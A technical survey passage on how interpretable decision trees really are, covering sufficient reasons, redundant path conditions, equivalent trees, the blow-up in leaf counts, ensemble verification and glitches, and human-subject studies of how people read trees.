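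The removal method fails here because fixing one more value can make the answer less certain. Consider a tree with three yes/no features that answers "no" when exactly two of them are "yes", and "yes" otherwise. It answers "yes" on five of the eight inputs, or 62.5%. Now take the input with three yeses and ask which of its values must be fixed for the tree to answer "yes" on at least 62.5% of matching inputs. None do, because the tree answers "yes" that often over all inputs. But the removal method starts with all three values fixed, and removing any one lowers the share to 50%, so it stops with all three still fixed.

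One exception is a monotone tree, in which changing a feature from "no" to "yes" never turns a "yes" answer into a "no". The benefits tree is monotone because none of its three warning signs can remove a flag. Arenas and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for finding irreducible reasons of this kind for monotone trees. They also give methods for finding both irreducible and smallest reasons when each part of the tree shares only a few features with the rest.

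Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, showed that the question becomes easier when it concerns the whole model instead of one decision. They fix some features at an input's values, draw the others at random, and calculate how likely the answer is to stay the same, averaged over all inputs. Fixing another feature can lower this probability for a particular input, but it never lowers the average. In the three-feature example, with all eight inputs equally likely, the average is 53% with no features fixed, 56% with one, 62.5% with two and 100% with all three.

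Removing features one at a time therefore works again, and Bassan and colleagues prove that it finds an irreducible set for a tree in polynomial time. However, they prove a similar result for neural networks and ensembles (models that combine many trees) if the average is over a fixed collection of data. So a tree's advantage matters a great deal for exact statements about single decisions, but much less for this kind of average.

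### Giving the hard questions to a solver

NP-hard questions are often manageable in practice. For example, good SAT solvers, which are programs for the satisfiability problem, often succeed on large formulas.

*A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2023) presents a query language for trees, built using SAT solvers. A user writes a question in a restricted form of logic, and the software searches for the answer. The user can ask for the smallest sufficient reason for a decision, a reason that two decisions share, or a reason that differs from one already found. The user can also tell the software to ignore a feature such as gender when it compares reasons.

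The language is deliberately restricted. An earlier language from some of the same researchers could not express "smallest sufficient reason", but it could express other questions that are probably too hard even for a method that makes a polynomial number of calls to a perfect solver. The new language can express the smallest sufficient reason and excludes those harder questions.

To find a smallest sufficient reason, the software turns the tree and the question into a formula and uses a solver to find any sufficient reason. It then searches for a smaller one, repeating this until the solver proves that there is none. Arenas and colleagues proved that the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the number of features, although a single round could in principle take very long. When they timed the software on random data, it answered questions in seconds on trees with thousands of nodes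 (tests and leaves together) and hundreds of features. It handles only yes/no features and two possible answers, so a bank with numerical features would first have to convert them.

They also trained trees with 500 leaves on handwritten digits, with 784 black or white pixels as the features. Each tree had to recognise one digit and reject the other nine. The results were mixed:

- For an image of a 1, the smallest sufficient reason was roughly a slanted stripe of white pixels with black pixels around it, which is a sensible way to recognise a 1.
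- For an image of a 3, adding one white pixel was enough to change the tree's answer.
- For an image of an 8, swapping black and white in the entire image left the answer unchanged.
- For the tree that recognises 1s, a set of pixels around the centre determined the answer on every possible image.

The image of the 3 shows the limits of a full listing. All 500 rules were available, yet the tree still depended on a single pixel in a way no sensible person would want. Finding a minimum change is one of the easy questions, so a scan of the rules would have found the pixel without a solver. But someone who only read the rules could easily have missed it, because the problem appears only when they compare a particular image with the rules for the other answer.

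### Needless tests on a path

The usual way to explain a tree's decision is to read out the path, but this can give a poor explanation. Suppose a claim is late, with no change of address and an earlier overpayment, so it follows the path x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1 to a flag. If the office sends the claimant those three conditions, the claimant may think the unchanged address counted against them. The test of x2 is needless here because the tree flags every late claim with an earlier overpayment, so those two conditions alone are the sufficient reason.

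*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) raises a general objection to calling trees interpretable, which is that a path can include conditions the answer doesn't depend on. In one example, a small tree predicts whether someone will play tennis. On a humid, overcast day, the path includes both the humidity and the overcast sky, but the tree gives the same answer on any overcast day.

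The difference in length between a path and a sufficient reason can be much larger. Suppose a tree must answer "yes" if at least one of m features is "yes". Whichever feature it tests first, a "yes" decides the answer and a "no" leaves the same problem with one feature fewer. The longest path to a "yes" answer therefore has m − 1 noes followed by a yes, and that yes alone is a sufficient reason. With 20 features, the path is 20 times as long as the reason. Izza and colleagues proved in their later paper that no learning method can avoid this, since every tree that computes the function exactly has such a path.

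They also measured how common needless tests are. In the 2020 experiments, paths with needless tests covered as much as 98% of the input space for some trees. The later study found needless tests in most of the example trees it took from textbooks and surveys. It also found them on between 55% and 75% of the paths in published trees built by methods that search for the best small tree, including one path that tested five features when two were enough.

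The share of paths with needless tests varies a lot between data sets. Izza and colleagues used a commercial tool designed to produce interpretable trees and found needless tests on 86% of the paths for a data set about cars, but on only 5% for one about a bank. On some more complex data sets, the needless features on a path outnumbered the useful ones by more than seven to one.

Their repair takes polynomial time:

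1. Take the conditions on a path and free one feature, so that it may have any value.
2. Search the tree for a leaf with a different answer that an input could now reach.
3. If there is no such leaf, leave the feature free. Otherwise, put its condition back.
4. Do the same for the next feature on the path.

On the path x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, freeing x1 makes the "on time" leaf reachable, so its condition must stay. Freeing x2 leads only to flags, so its condition is unnecessary. Freeing x3 makes the last "don't flag" leaf reachable, so its condition must stay too. Processing one path takes time at most proportional to the size of the tree times the number of features, and this time was negligible in the experiments.

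Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not be called interpretable if that means their explanations are short. This is a fair criticism of reading out paths, but the full listing is still complete and correct. The needless test also has a use in the listing. Without it, the third rule becomes "late, earlier overpayment", which overlaps with "late, address changed", and adding up the rules would count some claims twice. An office could sensibly keep the original rules for its auditors and use the shortened ones in its letters to claimants.

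### Different trees with the same behaviour

The order of the tests can also affect an explanation. The benefits tree tests for a changed address first, then for an earlier overpayment. A tree that tests for the overpayment first can make the same decisions, but some of its paths are different.

| Late claim with | Path if address comes first | Path if overpayment comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Changed address and earlier overpayment | Late, address changed | Late, earlier overpayment |
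| Changed address only | Late, address changed | Late, no earlier overpayment, address changed |
| Earlier overpayment only | Late, same address, earlier overpayment | Late, earlier overpayment |

In the first row, the two trees give the same claimant different explanations for the same decision. Removing needless tests doesn't help, because neither path has any. But the full set of sufficient reasons is the same for both trees, because that set depends only on how a tree behaves.

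McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, call two trees predictively equivalent if they give the same answer on every input. They show that the choice between equivalent trees affects feature importance, a score people often use to judge how much a model relies on each feature. A common version adds up how much each feature's tests reduce Gini impurity, weighting each reduction by the number of training cases that reach the test.

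Suppose the office trains on 400 late claims, with 100 for each combination of address and overpayment, and the past outcomes match the tree's answers. If the tree tests the address first, the address gets a score of 50 and the overpayment gets 100. If it tests the overpayment first, the scores are swapped. Both trees give the same answer for every claim, but an auditor could report from the first that overpayments matter twice as much as address changes, and from the second that they matter half as much.

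Missing values cause a similar problem. If the office knows that a claimant is late and was overpaid before, but not whether they have moved, a tree that tests the address first cannot continue without guessing, even though the answer is "flag" either way. The other tree reaches that answer without testing the address. McTavish and colleagues avoid the problem by rewriting a tree as a minimal set of sufficient conditions, with no order of tests. For the benefits tree, the conditions for a flag are "late and address changed" or "late and earlier overpayment". The rewritten model gives an answer whenever the known values are enough to determine it.

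To see how common equivalent trees are, McTavish and colleagues took several data sets and collected every tree whose score, which included a penalty for extra leaves, was close to the best possible. On data about whether people were rearrested after leaving prison, there were about 12,800 such trees on average, but only about 2,100 different behaviours. On data about who would accept a coupon, 666 trees had only 55 different behaviours. Averaging a feature's importance over all the good trees would therefore count some behaviours many times.

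McTavish and colleagues test for equivalence by comparing the rewritten forms. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, object that the rewriting takes exponential time and memory on some trees. It could also report a difference between equivalent trees if the program chose inconsistently among equally short forms. They prove that deciding equivalence, handling missing values and finding explanations without needless conditions can all be done in polynomial time. On trees they built to be hard for the rewriting, their methods were orders of magnitude faster. The rewriting may still be practical for small trees, which McTavish and colleagues had in mind.

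To check whether two trees are equivalent, an auditor can compare each rule from one tree with each rule from the other that gives a different answer, looking for a feature on which their conditions conflict. If every such pair conflicts, no input can get different answers from the two trees, so they are equivalent. The two benefits trees have eight such pairs, and all eight conflict. Two trees with 500 leaves each have at most 250,000 pairs, which a computer can check quickly.

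If a pair doesn't conflict, the trees disagree on every input that satisfies both rules. Suppose the office retrains its tree, and the new tree ignores overpayments and flags only late claims with a changed address. The old rule "late, same address, earlier overpayment" leads to a flag, and the new rule "late, same address" does not. Both apply to 128 of the 1,024 possible claims, and the other pairs all conflict, so those 128 are exactly the claims that the office would now treat differently. Neural networks in general have no comparable shortcut, since even comparing a network with a model that always answers "no" is NP-hard.

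## What happens as features and leaves multiply

The quick methods for analysing a tree all go through its leaves, so they are quick only when there are few leaves. Recording more features does not in itself add leaves, and the benefits tree would still have four rules if the office recorded a hundred features. But when the right answer depends on many features in combination, a tree may need a separate leaf for each of a huge number of combinations.

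### Answers that depend on every feature

The extreme case is parity, the question of whether the number of "yes" features is odd. A tree that computes parity correctly must test every feature on every path. If a path skipped a feature, switching that feature in an input that follows the path would change the parity but not the leaf, so the tree would give the wrong answer for one of the two inputs. Each leaf therefore covers a single input, and the full listing of the tree's behaviour is the same as the table of all inputs that it was supposed to replace. For n features the tree needs 2^n leaves, which is 1,024 for ten features and more than a billion for thirty.

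Tolerating some errors doesn't help. A leaf whose path skips a feature is right on exactly half of its inputs. With 20 features there are about a million inputs. A tree with 1,000 leaves can reliably classify at most 1,000 of them and gets half of the rest right, so its accuracy is at most 50.05%.

Parity is a simple function that a clerk can work out by counting. The diagrams with merging branches from the previous section also need few tests for it, because they only have to track whether the count so far is odd or even. That takes two tests per feature after the first, or 39 tests for 20 features. A tree can't merge its branches, so it has to repeat the later tests on each branch.

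Few real decisions resemble parity, but checklists are common and have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the benefits office investigates any claim with at least five of ten warning signs. Even if each path in the tree ends at the fifth yes or sixth no, the tree needs C(11, 5) = 462 leaves. Reordering the tests doesn't help, because all the signs count equally. For "at least ten of twenty", the tree needs 352,716 leaves. The resulting rules would be complete and correct but useless to a reader, because one sentence states the whole policy. A linear classifier with equal weights is the better model here, and counting the inputs that lead to each decision stays easy because the weights are small whole numbers.

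### What a slanted boundary costs

Approximating a slanted boundary with a staircase also multiplies a tree's leaves, and the increase is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose two features, x and y, each run from 0 to 1, with all combinations equally likely, and the right answer is "yes" when y is greater than x, so the boundary is the diagonal of a square.

A tree can cut the square into k vertical strips of equal width and split each strip once on y, at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. This gives 2k leaves. The errors in each strip form two right triangles between the step and the diagonal, each with legs of length 1/(2k) and an area of 1/(8k²). The 2k triangles have a total area of 1/(4k), so an error of 1% takes 25 strips and 50 leaves, and an error of 0.1% takes 500 leaves.

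The number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when one feature exceeds the average of all the others. The tree has to cut the range of each of the others into k parts, and every combination of parts needs its own split on the remaining feature. For d features, that makes 2k^(d−1) leaves.

| Features | Parts per feature for an error of at most 1% | Leaves |
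|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 17 | 578 |
| 4 | 14 | 5,488 |
| 10 | 8 | 268 million |

These figures are for evenly spaced cuts, where halving the error with ten features multiplies the number of leaves by about 2^9 = 512. A better arrangement of cuts might need fewer leaves.

Tests on weighted sums, described earlier, avoid the staircase. Upadhya and Cohen propose another kind of test, which applies a curve to a single feature and branches on whether the result is above zero. They prove that for any number B, there is a function for which an ordinary tree needs at least B more tests than one of theirs. Their proof uses a single feature, with the right answer alternating between "yes" and "no" as the feature's value increases. An ordinary tree needs a threshold at every change, while a single curve can cross zero at all of them. Their trees have fewer tests to read, but the reader has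 to study a graph at each one.

### Adding up many trees

People who find a single tree too inaccurate usually turn to an ensemble, which combines many trees. In a boosted ensemble, each leaf holds a number. The model adds up the numbers from the leaves an input reaches, one per tree, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. A random forest averages its trees' outputs or takes a vote. Each tree may be small enough to read, but to know the ensemble's answer, a reader has to know which leaf the input reaches in every tree.

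A region of the ensemble is a combination of leaves, one from each tree. T trees with L leaves each give L^T combinations, which is 64 for three trees of four leaves and about 2 × 10^90 for a hundred trees of eight. Many of these combinations have contradictory conditions that no input can satisfy, so the number of regions is smaller.

The thresholds set a second limit, because together they divide the input space into a grid of cells, and the ensemble gives a single answer within each cell. A hundred trees with eight leaves each contain 700 tests. With two features and 350 thresholds on each, the grid has 351² = 123,201 cells, and a computer can list them all. If the 700 thresholds are spread evenly over 20 features, the grid has 36^20 cells, or about 10^31. So extra features do make an ensemble harder to list, if the trees use them.

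Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, use these two limits to bound the time needed to check an ensemble. For K trees with n leaves each and d features, the time grows at worst like n^K or (2Kn)^d, whichever is smaller. This is polynomial if the number of trees or features is small and fixed, but real ensembles often have hundreds of trees and dozens of features.

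No method is likely to remove the exponential growth altogether. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that even deciding whether an ensemble ever answers "yes" is NP-complete. They start from a logical formula made of clauses, each joining three conditions with "or". The formula is true if every clause is true. For each clause, they build a tree with three tests and four leaves, exactly one of which is reached when all three conditions fail. If the formula has 13 clauses, that leaf holds −13 and the other three each hold +1.

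An input that makes every clause true gets a total of 13, while an input that fails any clause gets at most 12 − 13 = −1. The ensemble therefore outputs "yes" for some input exactly when the formula can be made true, and deciding whether it can is the satisfiability problem. Anyone could read each of these 13 trees in a few seconds. For a single tree, answering the same question only requires checking the leaves for a "yes".

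### Checking an ensemble without a list

Since nobody can list a large ensemble's regions, researchers ask narrower questions about it. The most common is whether a small change to an input's features can change the answer, which is a question about robustness. This matters for security, for example, because spammers look for small edits that get a message past a filter. When Kantchelian and colleagues compared several kinds of model on handwritten digits, tree ensembles had competitive accuracy but were the easiest to fool with small changes. Adding more than 11 million deliberately confusing images to a boosted model's training data made it much harder to fool, without any loss of accuracy.

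For a single tree, Chen and colleagues check robustness in time proportional to the tree's size. They measure the distance from the input to each box with a different answer and take the shortest. For ensembles, they use the fact that if every two boxes in a collection overlap, all of them share a common region. A program can therefore find the overlaps between the leaves of the first two trees, compare those overlaps with the leaves of the third tree, and so on, ignoring every leaf that a small change to the input couldn't reach.

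That is still too slow for hundreds of trees, so Chen and colleagues also offer an approximate version. It can prove that no change below a certain size alters the answer, but the true limit may be higher. On a 200-tree ensemble for recognising digits, trained to be robust, it took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for an exact solver. It proved that for 78% of test images the ensemble gives the right answer even if every pixel changes by up to a fifth of its range.

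*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the data set. The time grew exponentially with the size of the model, and verifying random forests took about ten times as long as verifying boosted trees.

Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, look for a different fault, the glitch, in which a slight increase in one feature changes the output abruptly and a further slight increase changes it back. For example, a university's model might reject applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65. Detecting glitches is NP-complete even if no tree is deeper than four tests, but their software settles most cases within about an hour and a half for ensembles with up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 and hundreds of features.

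The researchers found glitches in almost every published model they examined. They also trained a model to estimate whether a breast lump is malignant from measurements of its cells under a microscope. One feature is the number of concave points in the cells' outlines, and a higher number usually suggests cancer. But when the other features are held at certain values, a slight rise in this number makes the estimated risk drop sharply and then jump back up. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

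Counting all the cases where a feature affects the output is harder than finding one. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count the cells of the grid in which changing a chosen feature can shift the ensemble's output by more than a set amount. If the feature is protected, such as race, the count measures how much of the input space allows unequal treatment. For a single tree and one yes/no feature, comparing pairs of rules gives the count quickly.

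They tried 3,194 such problems on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths from 3 to 6, allowing half an hour for each problem. Encoding the whole ensemble as one diagram with merging branches, the nearest thing to a full listing, succeeded on 153, or fewer than 5%. The better of two existing counting programs solved 721. Their own program solved 1,552, just under half, by splitting the problem up and accepting an estimate with a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count. So a regulator who wants to know how often a medium-sized ensemble is sensitive to race may get a good estimate or nothing, and it is hard to know in advance which.

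### Rewriting an ensemble or a network as one tree

An ensemble is constant on each cell of its grid, so there is always a single tree that gives exactly the same answers. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) describes a program that finds the smallest such tree and applies it to random forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves, on six data sets. The table gives average leaf counts for trees built to be as shallow as possible. The last column of leaf counts shows the result of then removing every split that has all the training cases on one side.

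| Data | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the equivalent tree | Leaves after removing splits | Accuracy of forest | Accuracy after removing splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 36 | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 47 | 120 | 31 | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| Credit (FICO) | 47 | 71 | 16 | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Pulsars | 43 | 20 | 13 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 79 | 74.6% | 75.0% |
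| Wheat seeds | 56 | 451 | 22 | 79.0% | 79.0% |

For the pulsar data, the single tree is smaller than the forest it replaces. For breast cancer it is 37 times as large, and it still has 890 leaves when the program minimises leaves instead of depth. These forests are tiny by current standards, and the computing time grows exponentially with the number of features. A faster version, which does not look for the smallest tree, handled data with 50 features in under a minute. Vidal and colleagues also proved that checking whether a given tree matches a forest is NP-hard, whereas checking whether two trees match is easy.

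Neural networks can also be rewritten as trees, as Aytekin (2022) argued for several common designs in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*. For a ReLU network, the tree tests whether each unit is on or off, one at a time, starting with the first layer. The states of the earlier units determine which weighted sum decides the next one. The depth of the tree is at most the number of units, but the number of leaves can double with each unit. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, describe networks in which M units are enough to represent a tree with 2^M leaves, so 30 units can represent a tree with about a billion leaves.

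Being a tree is not enough to make a model interpretable. Aytekin presents the tree form as a way of making networks interpretable, and that may be fair for very small ones. But if a network has 1,000 units and reads images of 784 pixels, a single path through its tree can have 1,000 tests, each with 784 weights, so the rule for one image can contain 784,000 numbers.

Sheh and Monteath (2018) point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, as a deliberately silly example, that any program can explain itself, in a sense, by printing the contents of the computer's memory after every instruction. They write that, except for trivial problems, nobody could understand such a printout or use it efficiently. The benefits tree is readable because it has four leaves and tests features like lateness. A tree unrolled from a network usually has neither advantage.

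### Rules for inputs nobody has seen

The rules in every full listing cover all possible inputs, but the training cases cover only some of them. The step that shrank the forests' equivalent trees from 567 leaves to 33 on average depends on this weakness.

CART grows a tree by dividing groups of training cases, so every leaf contains at least one. But a leaf's region can extend far beyond its training cases. Suppose a bank trained Marton's credit tree on borrowers who were all under 70. The rule that gives credit to anyone aged 27 or over with a sufficient balance would also apply to a 97-year-old, even though the training data included no one that old. The rule is explicit, but a reader can't tell from it which part of the region is supported by evidence.

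Extra features make this worse even if the tree stays small. If a tree with 1,000 leaves is trained on a million cases with 100 yes/no features, the average leaf has 1,000 training cases but covers about 10^27 possible inputs.

Trees built by other methods can have leaves with no training cases at all. Vidal and colleagues point out that a tree equivalent to a forest has to copy it everywhere, including on impossible combinations such as "male" and "pregnant". The forest's answer there is an accident of how its trees' votes add up. In *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) also found empty leaves in trees that they trained gradually, the way developers train neural networks. Removing every branch that no training case had used cut the average tree from 60.7 leaves to 22.9 and left its accuracy unchanged. More than 60% of the rules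 had covered inputs absent from the training data.

The researchers measured accuracy on test cases from the same source as the training cases, so inputs that never occur in the training cases will rarely occur in the test cases. The test therefore can't show whether the removed rules gave better or worse answers than the pruned tree now gives. The pruned tree also no longer matches the original model. If an office uses a forest and its auditor reads the pruned tree, the auditor can miss how the forest behaves on unusual inputs, which are the ones people worry about.

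A bank can reduce the problem in two ways, both of which make the listing longer. It can print, next to each rule, the number of training cases that reached the leaf and the range of each feature among them. It can also give a region with no training cases its own rule, with the answer "refer to a member of staff".

### Features that mean nothing on their own

A readable rule also needs features that a reader can judge. The trees for handwritten digits in the previous section used single pixels as features. One of their rules might require pixel 212 to be white and pixels 350 and 407 to be black. Such a rule is exact, but nobody can say whether it is reasonable, because a single pixel has no fixed meaning. If the writer starts the digit slightly further to the left, the same pixels show different parts of it.

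The oncologists could recognise the breast cancer glitch as a fault because they know what concave points in a cell's outline usually indicate. No expert has such knowledge about pixel 407, so a similar glitch involving that pixel would probably look like one more arbitrary condition.

Developers can train a neural network to turn the pixels in an image of a digit into more meaningful features, such as whether the digit contains a closed loop, and then grow a tree on those features. The tree's rules become easy to read, but the features now come from an opaque model, and the full listing of the tree's behaviour doesn't cover that model's mistakes. If the network detects a loop where there isn't one, the tree will follow the wrong path even though its rules look fine.

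### What a readable tree gives up in accuracy

All this would matter little if small trees were nearly always as accurate as the alternatives. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a serious case that small models often are, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. She argued that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on such data once someone has prepared the features properly. People who can read a model also notice and fix errors in the data, which can make the final result more accurate. And if very many different models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple.

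The results of Vidal and colleagues give this some support. They deliberately chose data sets on which a forest clearly beat a single CART tree. Yet on the rearrest and credit data sets, a single tree with 31 and 16 leaves respectively was as accurate as the forest. So good small trees existed, and CART's greedy procedure had missed them. However, the forest had only ten shallow trees, and a stronger forest might have done better.

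In other comparisons, trees are moderately less accurate. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, built trees under a limit on how differently the model may treat groups such as men and women. At the same limit, the best complex models were on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than the trees on new cases. The trees, however, consistently achieved almost equal treatment, which the other methods rarely did.

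Park and colleagues compared single trees, at most four tests deep, with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on 21 data sets. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of real yeses and the share of real noes that a model gets right. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

| Method | What it produces | Mean balanced accuracy | Mean number of leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
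| GradTree | One tree, trained gradually | 0.762 | 11.5 |
| SPLIT | One tree, close to the best for its size | 0.790 | 6.1 |
| CART | One greedy tree | 0.822 | 10.3 |
| MBNDT (the authors' method) | One tree whose tests can have up to four outcomes | 0.832 | 20.6 |
| XGBoost | An ensemble | 0.865 | Not given |

The gap between XGBoost and the best kind of single tree averages 3.3 points, close to the figure from Jo and colleagues, but it varies widely between data sets. On electricity price data, XGBoost scored 0.912 and the best single tree 0.793. On six of the 21 data sets, a single tree did at least as well as XGBoost. These included data on credit applicants, blood donors and people's incomes, which are the kinds of data Rudin had in mind. The trees' success may come partly from the use of balanced accuracy as the measure, because MBNDT gives both outcomes equal weight during training,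 which helps its score when one outcome is rare.

A larger tree would not necessarily close the gap. When Park and colleagues relaxed the limit on leaves, the average MBNDT tree grew from 13.4 to 20.3 leaves, but balanced accuracy rose only from 0.827 to 0.836.

XGBoost is also no longer the strongest model to compare a readable tree with. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on a vast number of tables, often artificial ones, and can make predictions for a new table without the usual training. TabPFN's developers reported in 2025 that this foundation model clearly beat tuned boosted trees on data sets of up to 10,000 cases. Park and colleagues did not include such models, so a readable tree probably falls further behind the best opaque model than their figures suggest, at least on smaller data sets.

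### What optimal-tree solvers can do

If CART misses good small trees, a more thorough search should find them. Finding the smallest tree that fits the data is NP-hard, but the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of tests is fixed in advance. An algorithm by He and Little finds the most accurate tree with K tests. For N training cases, its worst-case running time grows like K! × N^(K+1). With 1,000 cases and three tests, that is about 6 trillion steps, which would take less than two hours at a billion steps a second. With ten tests, it is about 3.6 × 10^39 steps, far too many to be practical.

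Practical solvers avoid most of this work by ruling out large groups of trees early or searching a smaller set. Park and colleagues judged that the exact solvers would take too long on their larger data sets, so they used SPLIT, which searches carefully near the top of the tree and greedily lower down. On one data set, SPLIT still took two and a half hours, while CART took a second and a half.

A tree is optimal only for the score and the set of candidate trees that its developers chose, which is how SPLIT's near-optimal trees scored worse than CART's greedy ones. They were smaller, and SPLIT tries only a limited set of thresholds for each numerical feature. The score it optimises probably matters too. SPLIT minimises the number of errors, with a penalty for extra leaves. If 90% of past cases have the same outcome, a tree can make few errors by hardly ever predicting the other one, but balanced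 accuracy penalises this heavily. On the income data, SPLIT's balanced accuracy was 0.554, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Some solvers described as finding the best tree may not find it. *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundation* (He, 2025) criticises many papers for proving that their shortcuts are safe without proving that the basic search covers every possible tree. It also reports a test of two published algorithms, both described as finding the best tree for the same problem. On the same data, they returned different trees with very different error rates, so at least one must have missed the best tree, unless the two were solving different problems. A bank can still list and check every rule of a tree, however it found the tree, but the label "optimal" on a solver is weak evidence that no better tree of the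 same size exists.

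## How well people read trees

Whether people can read a small tree is a question about people, so it takes experiments to answer it. The experiments test different skills. Suppose a caseworker has the benefits office's tree and a late claim from someone who has moved:

- To run the tree by hand, the caseworker follows the path to a flag.
- To predict the effect of a small change, the caseworker works out what the tree would have answered if the claimant had not moved.
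- To grasp the whole tree, the caseworker has to see facts about all claims, such as that an earlier overpayment matters only if the claim is late.

Most experiments test the first two skills, which concern one decision at a time. But a full listing is meant to show everything the tree does, and readers need the third skill to use it that way.

### Following one case

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues compared trees with small neural networks and with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had made a full effort.

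Each participant worked with one model of each kind, in random order. The researchers trained the models on artificial data with two to five features, labelled only with letters so that nobody could use outside knowledge. For each model, participants worked out its yes/no output for one input. Then they answered a "what if" question by giving the model's output after a small change to one feature.

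| Model | Ran the model correctly | Answered "what if" correctly | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Small neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |
| Expected from guessing | 465 (50%) | 465 (50%) | about 233 (25%) |

Participants did clearly better with trees on both questions, and on the "what if" question they did no better than chance with neural networks. But the 77% figure may include lucky guesses. If everyone who couldn't do the task guessed, and half of those guesses were right, only about 54% of participants could run a tree.

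The way the models were displayed also favoured trees. Participants traced a path through a diagram for each tree, but worked through worksheets full of multiplications and additions for the other models. For the "what if" question, the worksheets showed the earlier calculations and left no blanks for new ones, while participants could simply trace the tree again from the top. That may be why they did equally well on both questions for trees. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because a logistic regression has no path to trace, but a better display might have narrowed the gap.

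The models also differed in how much work they required. Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs when it runs a model on an input. In a tree, each test takes three operations (fetching a value, checking whether the path has ended and making the comparison) and the leaf takes two, so a leaf at depth 5 takes 17 operations and a leaf at depth 10 takes 32. The largest networks took more than 100, and some people spent over half an hour on a network. No participant saw a tree or logistic regression with that many operations, so the study can't show whether people struggled because of the networks' form or just the number of steps.

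For trees, people's accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose, so people make more mistakes on long paths. The other two models showed no clear trend.

In a small study reported in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people worked through five prompts faster with a tree or a list of decisions than with a neural network, and rated the tree and the list as easier to use and interpret.

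### What slows readers down

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, compared different trees with one another rather than with other models. They drew 11 trees, with 3 to 11 leaves, that sort animals into classes such as mammals and birds. Of the 69 respondents, 52 completed the whole survey. The respondents were researchers, university staff and students, and nearly all had some training in data mining.

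| Task | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Say how the tree classifies an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Say which features must change, must stay the same or don't matter if the animal is to get a different class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Find the unusual property that sets a few members of a class apart | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

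The second task resembles a claimant's question about how to avoid a flag. On this task, students got 83% of the answers right and data-mining experts 96%. Paths through trees often contain needless conditions, and *No silver bullet* argues that people can't rely on inspecting a readable model by hand to find explanations without them.

The depth of the leaf a question was about made the most difference. In the first task, people took significantly longer to answer questions about deeper leaves in 13 of 18 comparisons, though they didn't make more mistakes. Extra leaves elsewhere in the tree also slowed people down, but not when the answer was near the top. So a large tree can be easy to use for common cases if they reach a leaf after one or two tests.

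Slack and colleagues did find that people made more mistakes on longer paths through a tree. Their participants were members of the public who had to compare numbers such as −80 with thresholds on features called "a" and "b". Piltaver's respondents were mostly trained, and their trees were at most seven tests deep and used familiar features, such as whether an animal has feathers.

Presentation also matters. Piltaver and colleagues asked respondents to compare pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3. On average, respondents preferred a diagram to plain text by 2.3 points, four leaves to ten by 1.9, and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.5. The preference for diagrams may be somewhat inflated because the survey used the same style of diagram throughout. Still, it is a reason to give an auditor a diagram instead of the plain text that scikit-learn's *export_text* prints.

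Respondents were also slower and less accurate at checking negative statements than positive ones, and this effect was larger than that of depth or the number of leaves. In a tree with yes/no features, half of all branches are "no" branches. An office can probably make its list easier to read by writing "same address" instead of "address not changed".

Another experiment, reported in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), used lists of rules. The researchers invented rules about which foods or medicines would suit various aliens, again so that participants couldn't rely on outside knowledge. They recruited 900 people online but analysed data from only 367, because more than half failed the practice questions. To study size, they used lists of 2, 5 or 10 lines.

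Among people who answered correctly, each extra line added about one second to the answer time. Each new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that the rules used repeatedly, added about six seconds. Answers took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept was named and defined separately than when the combination was written out wherever it occurred. So if the benefits office shortened its list by defining a "risky claim" as one with a changed address or an earlier overpayment, it would need only one rule for flags, but readers might take longer to use the list.

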